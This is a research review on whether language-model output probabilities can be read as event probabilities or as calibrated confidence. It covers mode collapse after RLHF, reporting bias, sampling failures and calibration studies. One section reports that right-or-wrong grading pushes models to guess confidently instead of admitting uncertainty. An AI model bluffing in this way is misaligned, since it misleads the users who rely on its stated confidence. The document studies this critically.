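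The usual penalty also does little to stop the model from dropping an option completely. If the model goes from the 70–30 split to answering "heads" every time, the KL divergence is only ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. If the two distributions in the formula are swapped, so that the average runs over the starting model's outputs, the divergence is infinite because the new model never answers "tails". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), supervised fine-tuning minimizes the swapped version, which heavily penalizes missing options, while reward training minimizes the usual version, which lets the model concentrate on one high-reward region. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both versions during reward training. A larger β sharply reduced the usual version, but the swapped version fell much more slowly, and the model still dropped lines of reasoning that the starting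 model had used.

Swapping the distributions in the penalty would not keep the coin at 0.7 either. A result in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that the probability of tails would then be at most 0.75β, so heads would get at least 0.9925 at β = 0.01. As β decreases, the probability of tails would shrink roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially.

### Evidence of narrower output

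Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with their RLHF versions. It tested how well each model predicted text from nine collections, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, news and conversations with chatbots. The RLHF versions were consistently worse, even on the chatbot conversations. They were still worse after all the models had been trained further on each collection.

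Some of that gap could come from overconfidence alone. Li and colleagues tested this with a version of Shannon's guessing game, which depends only on how a model ranks the possible next tokens. They used passages whose last word is predictable from the whole passage. The 7-billion-parameter base model ranked an average of 7.6 wrong tokens above the right one, and its RLHF version ranked 10.0. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the figures were 6.2 and 8.6. Sharpening the base model's probabilities would have left its rankings unchanged, so RLHF had also changed how the models ranked continuations. That makes it harder to recover the base model's estimates by softening a chatbot's probabilities.

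The RLHF models were most confident when continuing their own writing, where the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. The average for base models continuing their own writing was well below 0.7. On human-written text, the RLHF models spread their probability slightly more widely than the base models did. A high token probability in a chatbot's answer therefore partly reflects that the model is continuing its own writing, whatever the question.

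Li and colleagues also sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. For the RLHF models, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in an average of 60% of the responses to a prompt. The base models' responses overlapped much less, even though the researchers had adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of short phrases. Li and colleagues suggest the repeated passages work as an outline, because a model can plan a long answer more easily if it can predict what it will write later. They think some trade-off between predicting text and acting towards a goal is unavoidable for a model of fixed size.

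In GX-Chen and colleagues' simpler explanation, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. If one way of opening an essay gets a reward of 0.8 and another gets 0.7, a β of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 22,000. Openings would then be nearly identical even if readers only slightly preferred one. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment by Li and colleagues does not distinguish between them.

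Llama 2 and OLMo are old models, but later work describes the same tendency in models trained with verifiable rewards. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that this training often raises accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt will solve almost every problem at least once in ten tries. If, after training, it always solves 60% of the problems and always gives the same wrong answer to the rest, its single-attempt accuracy rises to 60%, but the share it solves in ten tries falls to 60%. Its sampling frequencies, read as confidence, would then be 100% for every answer, including the wrong ones.

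Wagner and Abend argue that mode collapse may be optimal when a prompt asks a question, because the best response is the single best answer. The formula supports this argument when one answer has a higher expected reward than the rest. It doesn't show that the poorer rankings Li and colleagues found are desirable, or that a model should discard equally good answers.

Methods that restore variety don't necessarily restore useful probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely. This is useful for designing molecules or writing stories, but equal probabilities are wrong for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which is meant to make probabilities proportional to rewards. For this coin, that would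 give 0.7 and 0.3, but only because the expected rewards happen to equal the chances of heads and tails.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The best one-word answer also depends on how the grader scores "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues consider tests that award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it partial credit, though possibly less than for a passable answer containing false statements.

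"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example in which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each reply looked like a statement of fact, and only repeating the question showed how little information was behind it.

The reward formula shows how strong this incentive would be if developers trained directly on right-or-wrong grades. At β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a guess with a 30% chance of being right, relative to "I don't know", by exp(3), or about 20. It would raise the odds of a random birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, by only 3%. The incentive to bluff is therefore strong when a guess has a reasonable chance of being right and weak when it has almost none, unless β is very small.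 So this mechanism does not explain the birthday answers well. A habit of answering every question, learned from many other examples, seems a more likely cause.

Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to developers' incentives as well as models'. Benchmarks don't usually set the training reward, but a company that wants to rank highly on them has a reason to favor training that produces guesses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think the same priorities hurt calibration. They write that post-training harms it even when accuracy improves, and none of the nine recent model reports they reviewed included a calibration score.

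Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be to answer. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At confidence c, the expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 at 0.9. If a model follows these rules and answers at 0.5 but not at 0.75, its confidence is between those values, although the token probability of its answer could still be close to 1.

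### Examples in the prompt

A user can change a model's output distribution without training it, by putting examples of questions and answers in the prompt. Wagner and Abend describe the effect with Bayes' rule. Their imagined writer uses some rule f to turn beliefs into words, such as "always give the likelier outcome". The probability of each rule given the prompt is

p(f | prompt) ∝ p(f) × p(prompt | f)

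On this account, training on rewards changes p(f), the model's general tendency to use a rule. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model which rule goes with which kind of prompt. Examples in the prompt act through the last factor, by making the prompt more probable under some rules than others, and don't change the model's parameters.

Suppose a prompt describes the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and a model treats two kinds of guesser as equally likely. One always calls heads, and the other calls heads 70% of the time. The model should give "heads" a probability of 0.85. If the prompt also includes five earlier calls by the same guesser, all of them heads, the first kind becomes much more likely, because the second would produce that run only 17% of the time. The probability of "heads" then rises to about 0.96. A single call of tails among the five would rule out the first kind and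 lower the probability of "heads" to 0.7. The earlier calls are guesses rather than results of flips, so they give the model no new information about the coin.

### Averaging over reasoning traces

Because the token probability of a final answer depends on the reasoning trace before it, getting the probability of the answer given only the question means averaging over the traces the model might have written:

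p(Yes | question) = Σ p(trace | question) × p(Yes | question, trace)

There are too many possible traces to list, but averaging over a sample of them gives an estimate. Suppose someone asks a model ten times whether a bill will pass. Seven traces end with arguments in favor, and the model then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99. The other three end with arguments against, and "Yes" gets 0.01. The average is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, whereas any single run would have given 0.99 or 0.01.

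Counting sampled answers gives nearly the same result. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) did this with models choosing actions in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each of 710 points in the simulation, the researchers sampled 64 responses with reasoning and counted how often each action came up. They read token probabilities directly only when the model chose an action without reasoning first.

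Precise estimates require many sampled traces. If the true share of "Yes" answers is 70%, ten traces give a standard error of about 14 percentage points and 64 traces give about 6. Reducing it to 2 points takes more than 500 traces.

The average across reasoning traces is still the probability that the model answers "Yes", so rewarding correct answers pushes it towards 0 or 1, just as it does for a one-word guess. If the answers differ across traces, the model's reasoning can lead to either one, but an average of 0.70 would match the bill's chances only if the traces happened to split in the same proportion. A trace may also contain an explicit estimate, such as "about 70%", before its final "Yes", and averaging only the final answers discards that estimate.

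## Why is the probability of a sentence not the probability of what it describes?

A token probability is the probability of a piece of text. To use it as the probability of an event, a forecaster has to decide which texts describe the event and assume that people write those texts as often as the event happens. Either step can fail even if the model has learned its training text perfectly.

### One event, many descriptions

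Suppose a prompt asks how a coin landed, and a model has four possible answers. It gives "heads" a probability of 0.40, "the coin landed on heads" 0.25, "tails" 0.25 and "probably heads" 0.10. Comparing only the one-word answers puts heads at 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25), or 0.62. But two answers clearly report heads, and their combined probability is 0.65, against 0.25 for tails. The longer wording takes probability away from the shorter one without making heads any less likely.

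Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Bathtub" is a good answer that isn't on the list, and it takes probability away from "whirlpool bath", which is already a rare phrase. Similarly, GPT-3 preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switched to "Canada" when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA".

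One way to correct for this is to divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.004 after the question and 0.0004 after the lead-in, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.001 and 0.00001. The question makes "puddle" 10 times as likely and "whirlpool bath" 100 times as likely, so "whirlpool bath" gets the higher adjusted score. With the largest GPT-3 model, the adjustment raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on a set of easy school science questions from 73.5% to 63.3%.

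The adjusted score can help choose an answer, but it is a poor forecast because it removes base rates along with the effects of wording. Suppose 2% of opposition bills pass, and a news report raises one bill's chance to 10%. Passing is now 5 times as likely as before and failing is 0.92 times as likely, so the adjusted score favors "pass" for a bill that has a 90% chance of failing. A phrase can be rare because few people use it or because what it describes seldom happens, and the division corrects for both.

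*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competing wordings can't change a model's choice if all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. In the coin example, the unlisted strings have 0.35 and the gap between "heads" and "tails" is 0.15, so a different choice was possible. A forecaster needs a stricter guarantee because the size of the probability matters as well as the ranking. If "heads" had 0.55, "tails" 0.30 and all other strings 0.15, heads would be certain to come first, but its total probability across all wordings could be anything from 0.55 to 0.70.

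A more direct repair is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing. Wagner and Abend write this with a function φ that maps each string w to the event it describes:

p(event y | prompt) = Σ p(w | prompt), over all strings w with φ(w) = y

Researchers who test calibration often group answers by meaning. The simplest version only merges spellings of the same word. For example, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) adds together the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space.

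It is less clear how φ should treat "probably heads", Wagner and Abend's example. Counting it as heads brings the total for heads to 0.75. But by that rule, a model that always answered "probably heads" would have a probability of 1 for heads, even though its answer allows for tails. Splitting the phrase's probability 70–30 between heads and tails gives heads a total of 0.72, but the 70 has to come from the meaning of "probably", so the split already relies on a stated probability. Models and people may also interpret "probably" differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models' numerical readings of such words differ from people's in a consistent direction, though less for positive words such as "likely" and "probable". Asking for an explanation made each model's readings more consistent but did not correct the difference.

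The probability of a long answer is even harder to interpret as a forecast, because the answer may describe several events. A paragraph about a housing bill, for example, may mention a committee vote, a court case and an election.

### What people leave out

Even a perfect grouping of strings would only measure how often people write about an event, and people tend to leave out what their readers will assume. Researchers call this gap between text and world reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured it by counting word sequences in large collections of text. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) connects it to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give only as much information as the conversation requires. Bananas are typically yellow, but "green banana" appears 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized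 books.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose people write about 100 bananas, of which 95 are yellow and 5 are green. They mention the color of 2% of the yellow ones and 60% of the green ones. That produces an average of 1.9 mentions of yellow and 3 of green, so green accounts for 61% of the mentions and 5% of the bananas. In terms of odds,

odds of green in text = odds of green in the world × (mention rate for green / mention rate for yellow)

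which here is (5/95) × (0.60/0.02), or about 1.58. More text would not help, because a hundred times as many bananas would give the same 61%. Anyone who knew that writers mention green 30 times as readily could divide by 30 and recover the true odds. But the mention rates are hard to learn from text, because a sentence that omits a banana's color doesn't reveal what the color was.

Paik and colleagues tested for this bias with 521 common objects. They asked crowd workers to rate how often each object appears in each of 11 colors and turned the ratings into distributions. In the digitized books, a color word came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical color, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any color, such as cars. For the 198 objects with one typical color, the most frequent color in the books matched the workers' top choice only 43.9% of the time.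 The top choices of three early language models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, matched the workers' between 34.3% and 42.9% of the time. The models' color distributions also correlated more strongly with the text than with the workers' ratings.

Larger models did much better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave models prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of the 11 color words. After five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model ranked the right color first for 82.3% of the single-color objects, compared with 19.7% for the smallest. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did so for 80.8%. Across all the objects, PaLM's correlation with the ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66 between its smallest and largest versions, while its correlation with the counts from books fell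 from 0.62 to 0.60.

Wagner and Abend cite the banana result from 2021 as evidence that language models inherit reporting bias. That result is out of date as a claim about what a model can learn from text, because large models can evidently work out that bananas are yellow from text that more often calls them green. But the newer result doesn't mean that token probabilities can safely be used as frequencies. The prompt asks about "most" bananas, so the best continuation is "yellow" whether 60% or 99% of bananas are yellow, and the worked examples further encourage a single right answer. The ratings can't settle whether the probabilities match frequencies either. The ratings put carrots at only about 80% orange, which suggests that they are a better guide to which color is most common than to how common it is.

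Large models may have the information needed for a good estimate, but their token probabilities in ordinary prose still depend on what people choose to mention. A model that continues recipes and travel stories well should give "green" a high probability as the word before "banana", however much it has learned about fruit.

### A writer with beliefs and aims

Wagner and Abend address these problems together by modeling an imagined writer whose aims determine how they put their beliefs into words. A perfect language model gives each string the probability that such a writer would produce it, given everything the prompt implies about the writer's situation. Wagner and Abend consider three situations.

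Different strings, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", can describe the same outcome, and their token probabilities reflect how people phrase things.

In another case, the writer has seen the toss. The token probability then equals the event probability if writers always report the result truthfully, but not if they report one result more often than the other. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time and writers mention 60% of the heads and 35% of the tails. Reports of heads then make up 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.105), or 80%, of all reports, the figure assumed for ordinary writing in the earlier comparison of tasks. Writers who lie or misread the coin would also distort this share.

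The remaining situation is the one that most resembles forecasting. The writer has not seen the outcome and has to guess. If b stands for the writer's beliefs and f for a rule that turns them into a guess, then

p("heads" | prompt) = Σ p(f | prompt) × p(f(b) = heads)

The sum runs over all the rules the writer might use. Wagner and Abend give two conditions that together make the sum equal to the event probability. The first is correct belief, meaning the writer's estimate matches the coin's true chance, and the second is faithful reporting, meaning the writer picks each guess at random with the probability they assign to that outcome.

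A writer who correctly believes that the chance of heads is 0.7 but always gives the likelier answer writes "heads" with probability 1. A writer who wrongly believes that the chance is 0.6 and answers at random in proportion to that belief writes it with probability 0.6. These errors can cancel out. If all writers believe the chance is 0.6, and a quarter of them always give the likelier answer while the rest answer in proportion to their belief, the overall probability of "heads" is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7, which is the true chance. Wagner and Abend accept that such coincidences can happen but see no reason to expect them.

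Faithful reporting means probability matching, or giving each answer with the probability that it is correct. This gets fewer guesses right than always giving the more likely answer, so training that rewards correct answers discourages it.

If the prompt asks for the probability itself, a writer who wants to be accurate has no reason to give a number other than the one they believe. This removes the error that comes from writing something different from what they believe, but the belief itself can still be wrong. A writer who wrongly believes 0.6 will write 0.6. The argument also assumes that the writer wants to be accurate. One who wants to sound decisive might believe 0.7 and write 0.9.

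### Models trained on a known distribution

Nobody knows the true distribution of English sentences, which makes it hard to check how well a model has learned it. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* (AAAI 2026), Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a small language. Its sentences are the numbers from zero to two million written in words, such as "one hundred and nine". The researchers chose a probability for every number, drew a training sample amounting to a tenth of the language, and trained a model with 6.3 million parameters on that sample alone. Any mismatch between the model's probabilities and the chosen ones therefore had to come from learning.

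The table shows the KL divergence between the true and learned distributions at the first and last training checkpoints. A divergence of 0 is a perfect match.

| Distribution of the numbers | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Every number equally likely | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Probability rises steadily with the number | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Probability rises and falls in a cycle of 10 | 0.427 | 0.007 |
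| Probability rises and falls in a cycle of 3 | 0.688 | 0.732 |
| Binomial, concentrated near one million | 82.1 | 24.9 |

The binomial figure looks worse than it is. The learned curve followed the true one closely around its peak, but KL divergence is very sensitive to errors in probabilities close to 0. The model did fail to learn the cycle of 3, and spread its probability almost evenly across the numbers instead. In a cycle of 10, the probability depends on a number's last digit, which can be read from its last word. For example, a model can learn that numbers ending in "twelve" and numbers ending in "two" have the same probability. In a cycle of 3, the probability depends on the remainder after division by 3, which can't easily be read from the words.

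These results support the part of Wagner and Abend's table in which token probabilities can match the world if the training text reports events completely and faithfully. The sample met that requirement, since each number appeared in proportion to its probability, and in most cases the model learned the distribution well. The failure shows that faithful data may not be enough if the probability depends on something the model can't work out from the words. A much larger model might manage the division, so this failure is weak evidence about current systems.

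Ranga and colleagues also found that, even with faithful data, models gave too much probability to short numbers that often appear inside longer ones. The error was worst for "one", which is also part of "one hundred and nine" and many other numbers. The researchers suggest that the same bias could raise the probability of common words in ordinary language models, including "yes" as an answer. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

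### Coins and marbles in the prompt

With ordinary models, researchers can set a known chance by stating it in the prompt. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) first compared the probabilities that models gave "heads" and "tails" after 50 variants of "I flipped a coin and it landed on". All the models they tested favored heads. They then added sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time", with different percentages. The base models mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%, regardless of the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, especially when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%. Among base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference.

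The wording of the prompt implies that the writer saw the toss, so a preference for guessing the more likely outcome can't explain the result. Reporting bias can't fully explain it either. Suppose that, because of writers' habits, 70% of the fair coin tosses described in text come up heads. Those habits multiply the odds of heads by 2.33, so a coin that lands heads 20% of the time would come up heads in about 37% of descriptions. The models' probabilities stayed near 70% in the experiment, so the information about the coin had little effect on them.

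Examples of coin flips shifted the models' token probabilities in roughly the right way, while a plain statement of the coin's bias did not. Listing three flips of a biased coin in the prompt brought the probabilities noticeably closer to the true bias, though even 100 flips did not bring them all the way. In another test, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. The models' probabilities followed Bayes' rule quite closely, provided that older flips were given less weight. For example, if each flip counts for 90% as much as the one after it, the total weight of the evidence never exceeds 10 times that of the latest flip, however long the list. Listing flips may have worked better than stating the bias because a list is itself a pattern of text to continue.

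Lovering and colleagues ran a larger set of tests, with about 200,000 problems based on several kinds of story. In one, a boy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model completes the sentence that says which color he took. The chance of red is just over 50%, but OpenAI's gpt-4o gave it a probability of 99.7%. In other stories, lightning strikes one of several trees, or the model has to give a number from a range in which every number is equally likely. The researchers tested eight open-weight models, each in a base and a chat version, and four OpenAI models.

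Chat versions of the models usually put more of their total probability on the options in the story. For one of Google's Gemma models, that share rose from 0.39 to 0.99 on the marble problems. But the chat versions put too much of that probability on one option, and some were less accurate than simple rules such as always giving the more numerous color 70%.

Gpt-4o's answer about the 99 red marbles is what Wagner and Abend would expect from a model trained to guess well, since red is very slightly more likely. Their account is a worse fit for gpt-4o-mini, which often picked the first option in the prompt regardless of the numbers. Llama-3.1-8B tended to pick the second. With 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones, a model that picks the first color is right only 15% of the time if red comes first, and no sensible aim leads to that answer. The researchers had also told the chat models to match their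 probabilities to the numbers in the story, so the models failed to follow an explicit instruction.

Lovering and colleagues start from the view that token probabilities should match the chances of events in a story, and their reason is practical. If a city has hundreds of equally good restaurants and a chatbot recommends the same one to everybody, no user gets bad advice, but the other restaurants lose customers. This is a fair argument for varied output when many people ask the same question. Wagner and Abend's reply to the general problem is that a model can write out the probabilities for a random choice. Other software could then make the draw.

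### Describing a chance and acting on it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares a model's ability to sample from a distribution with its ability to describe it. A prompt told gpt-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it chose A every time, and when the percentages were reversed, it always chose B. When asked in a single call to describe the original distribution, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30.

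Jang and colleagues measured errors by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a 70–30 target, always choosing A gives an error of 0.30. Across five targets, gpt-4o's average error when sampling was 0.52 with a plain prompt and 0.43 with the best of seven alternative prompts, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. When it described the distribution, the error was 0.03.

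Raising the temperature to OpenAI's maximum of 2 could not fix the problem. For some targets, the logits of the top two options differed by more than 14, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one. A 70–30 split has odds of 2.33, whose logarithm is 0.85, so producing that split would require a temperature of about 14 / 0.85, or 16.5.

The same study compared three open-weight models with their base versions:

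| Model | Average error on five targets, base | Average error, instruction-tuned | Error on the 70–30 target, base | Error on the 70–30 target, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Instruction tuning increased every model's average error, but the tuned Llama model sampled the 70–30 target almost perfectly. In the OLMo-2 family, the average error grew with each phase of training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Further pretraining on code and other text did not have this effect on Qwen. These results fit the earlier explanation that training on single answers narrows a model's output.

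That account can explain why gpt-4o always chooses the likelier of two options, but not how it behaves when all options are equally good. It answered heads 85% of the time when asked to flip a coin, and 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. Someone grading the answers one at a time would have no reason to prefer 42 to 41. Five other model families also had favorite numbers, though not all the same one.

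Other studies describe a similar split. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a model was good at judging whether a series of ones and zeros generated by ordinary software could have come from a given distribution, but the series it generated itself contained too many ones. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) calls this a gap between knowledge and behavior, and warns against using the probability a model states to predict how often it will give an answer. A forecaster could make the opposite mistake by counting gpt-4o's answers to estimate the chance of A. The estimate would be 100%, even though the model could have reported 70% if asked.

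Those descriptions were accurate, but the model only had to repeat a target given in the prompt, which is much easier than estimating real outcomes, such as those in census records. An earlier paper, *What Are the Odds?* (Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues, 2024), asked models to calculate probabilities from a description of a distribution, for example the chance that a value from a normal distribution lies between two limits. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were off by an average of 21 percentage points, and those of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra by 19. These models were much weaker at mathematics than today's, but their errors show that a stated probability can be badly wrong when the model has to work it out. The experiments with known chances are therefore good evidence against reading token probabilities as event probabilities, but only weak evidence that stated probabilities are right.

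### What people say and what is true

Text also records opinions, and the share of people who hold an opinion can be very different from the chance that it is true. Wagner and Abend use the shape of the Earth as an example. Carsey School's *Conspiracy vs. Science* reports that about 10% of 1,134 US adults surveyed in 2021 agreed that the Earth is flat. A model that matched these opinions would give about one user in ten the answer that the Earth is flat, but nobody with access to the scientific evidence should assign that claim a probability of 10%.

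Opinion can also change when the evidence has not. In 2021, 12% of survey respondents agreed that astronauts did not really land on the Moon. The Carsey School's *Can the Government Control Hurricanes?* found that agreement was at least five points higher in 2025. A model that tracked opinion would have had to raise its probability that the landings were a hoax, even though the facts had not changed.

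Even a survey answer may not reveal a person's belief. Hill and Roberts (2022), in *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, argue that the way researchers measure public opinion may inflate apparent support for conspiracy theories. Training text is a less reliable guide to belief than a survey, because nobody selects or weights its writers to represent the population. Most people never post about the shape of the Earth, so text on the subject overrepresents those who post about it every day.

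The share of people who give an answer can also be lower than the chance that the answer is right. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. About 60% of them will give the right answer, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Wagner and Abend use this effect, often called the wisdom of crowds, to criticize studies that treat the share of human labelers who choose an answer as the probability that it is correct. The effect depends on people making independent mistakes. If they all read the same false report, a large majority can be wrong.

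There is still a good case for models that can match a population's opinions. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) call this distributional pluralism, one of several ways a model could represent diverse views, and Meister and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for it. Someone who wants to know how a country would answer a survey is asking about the distribution of opinion, and many survey questions, such as whether taxes are too high, have no correct answer. If 40% of the population would say yes, the right estimate is 40%.

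Wagner and Abend object to sampling for this purpose too, because a user who asks one question gets one opinion, stated with full confidence, and learns nothing about the others. They prefer a reply that describes the range of views, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. That seems right for a user who wants to understand a debate, but it is less useful to a researcher who needs a thousand simulated people to answer separately and then react to each other.

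Jang and colleagues' criticism of Meister and colleagues is harder to accept in full. They say the benchmark confuses human variation with correctness, but on a question of opinion, human variation is what the model should estimate. The benchmark's main result also favors their own method. By their account, Meister and colleagues found that asking a model to describe a distribution of opinions works better than sampling answers and counting them.

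Jang and colleagues confirmed this with 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with five possible answers. For the sampling method, gpt-4o answered each question as 100 different people, with details such as age, income and party taken from real survey data. The resulting distributions had an average error of 0.46. When the model instead wrote the percentages for the whole population in one reply, the average error was 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where these written percentages were least accurate, their average error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for sampling.

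The simulated people were too consistent. In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls, 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Varying the option order and question wording between calls reduced the average error from 0.46 to 0.36, which may help researchers who need separate answers. An error of 0.22 is still large, since more than a fifth of the responses would have to change to match the survey. Researchers could not check the error for a population that nobody has surveyed.

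Even when a model states a percentage, it may not be the probability of the event being forecast. For example, a model could correctly write that 60% of voters expect a housing bill to pass and that the bill has a 35% chance of passing. A percentage can also describe how often something appears in text. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points this out about Verbalized Sampling, a method in which a model lists several answers with a probability for each. Its developers tested those probabilities on questions such as naming a US state by comparing them with how often each name occurs in a collection of text. A close match would show that the model can estimate how often people write "California", but not whether it can estimate the probability of an event.

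## Do output probabilities show how likely an answer is to be right?

Trivia, exam and school mathematics questions have known answers, so researchers can immediately score a model's confidence that its answers are right, across thousands of questions. Base models are well calibrated on these questions when they answer directly, but many post-trained models are overconfident. Researchers disagree about whether that overconfidence is a fault. It is also unclear whether good calibration on trivia is a reason to trust a model's probabilities for future events.

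### Early results on multiple-choice questions

In an early study from Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt listed the possible answers with letters, such as "(A) Barack Obama" and "(B) George Washington", and the researchers read off the probability of each letter. Each answer is a single token in this format, so its probability isn't split between different wordings.

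The questions came from BIG Bench (a large public collection of tests), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and several smaller sets. The largest models were well calibrated, even on logic questions that were difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

The result depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, even after seeing examples. In another format, the prompt proposed one answer and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was again well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

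Models had more difficulty judging their own answers. Without examples, the probability a model gave to "True" was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially for questions with short answers.

In a brief side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that versions of the models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 fixed most of the problem on three sets of questions. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. They warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

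OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same pattern in a more capable model. On part of MMLU, the pretrained version's probabilities for options A to D closely matched how often each was right. After post-training, calibration was significantly worse. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because the two versions were equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried.

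Answers with the same token probability can also differ greatly in accuracy from one model to another. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% at a similar probability.

Small chat models vary widely in how well their token probabilities are calibrated. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam set with ten options per question. The models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. The calibration error of their token probabilities ranged from 0.085 for a Llama model to 0.497 for a Gemma model, and their stated confidence was even less well calibrated.

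Results vary between studies partly because of how calibration is measured. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that, with the same models and questions, how they rescaled the probabilities of the answer letters changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. Two of the five models had a calibration error smaller than that.

### Fifty answers to each question

Lettered options are unusual outside exams. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple studied questions that a model answers in its own words. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. For mathematics, software could usually extract and compare the final answers. For other questions, a second language model extracted a short answer from each full-sentence reply and judged which answers agreed.

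Suppose we ask the model where a novelist was born, and 35 of its 50 answers mean Lyon, 10 mean Nantes and 5 mean Paris. Its confidence is then 0.7, however it worded the 35 answers, and it is right if the novelist was born in Lyon. The model is calibrated if its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions on which its confidence is 0.7.

The researchers took up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia, and SimpleQA contains factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level ones. The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt included five worked examples that showed whether to answer in a word or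 phrase, in a sentence or, for mathematics, after a reasoning trace.

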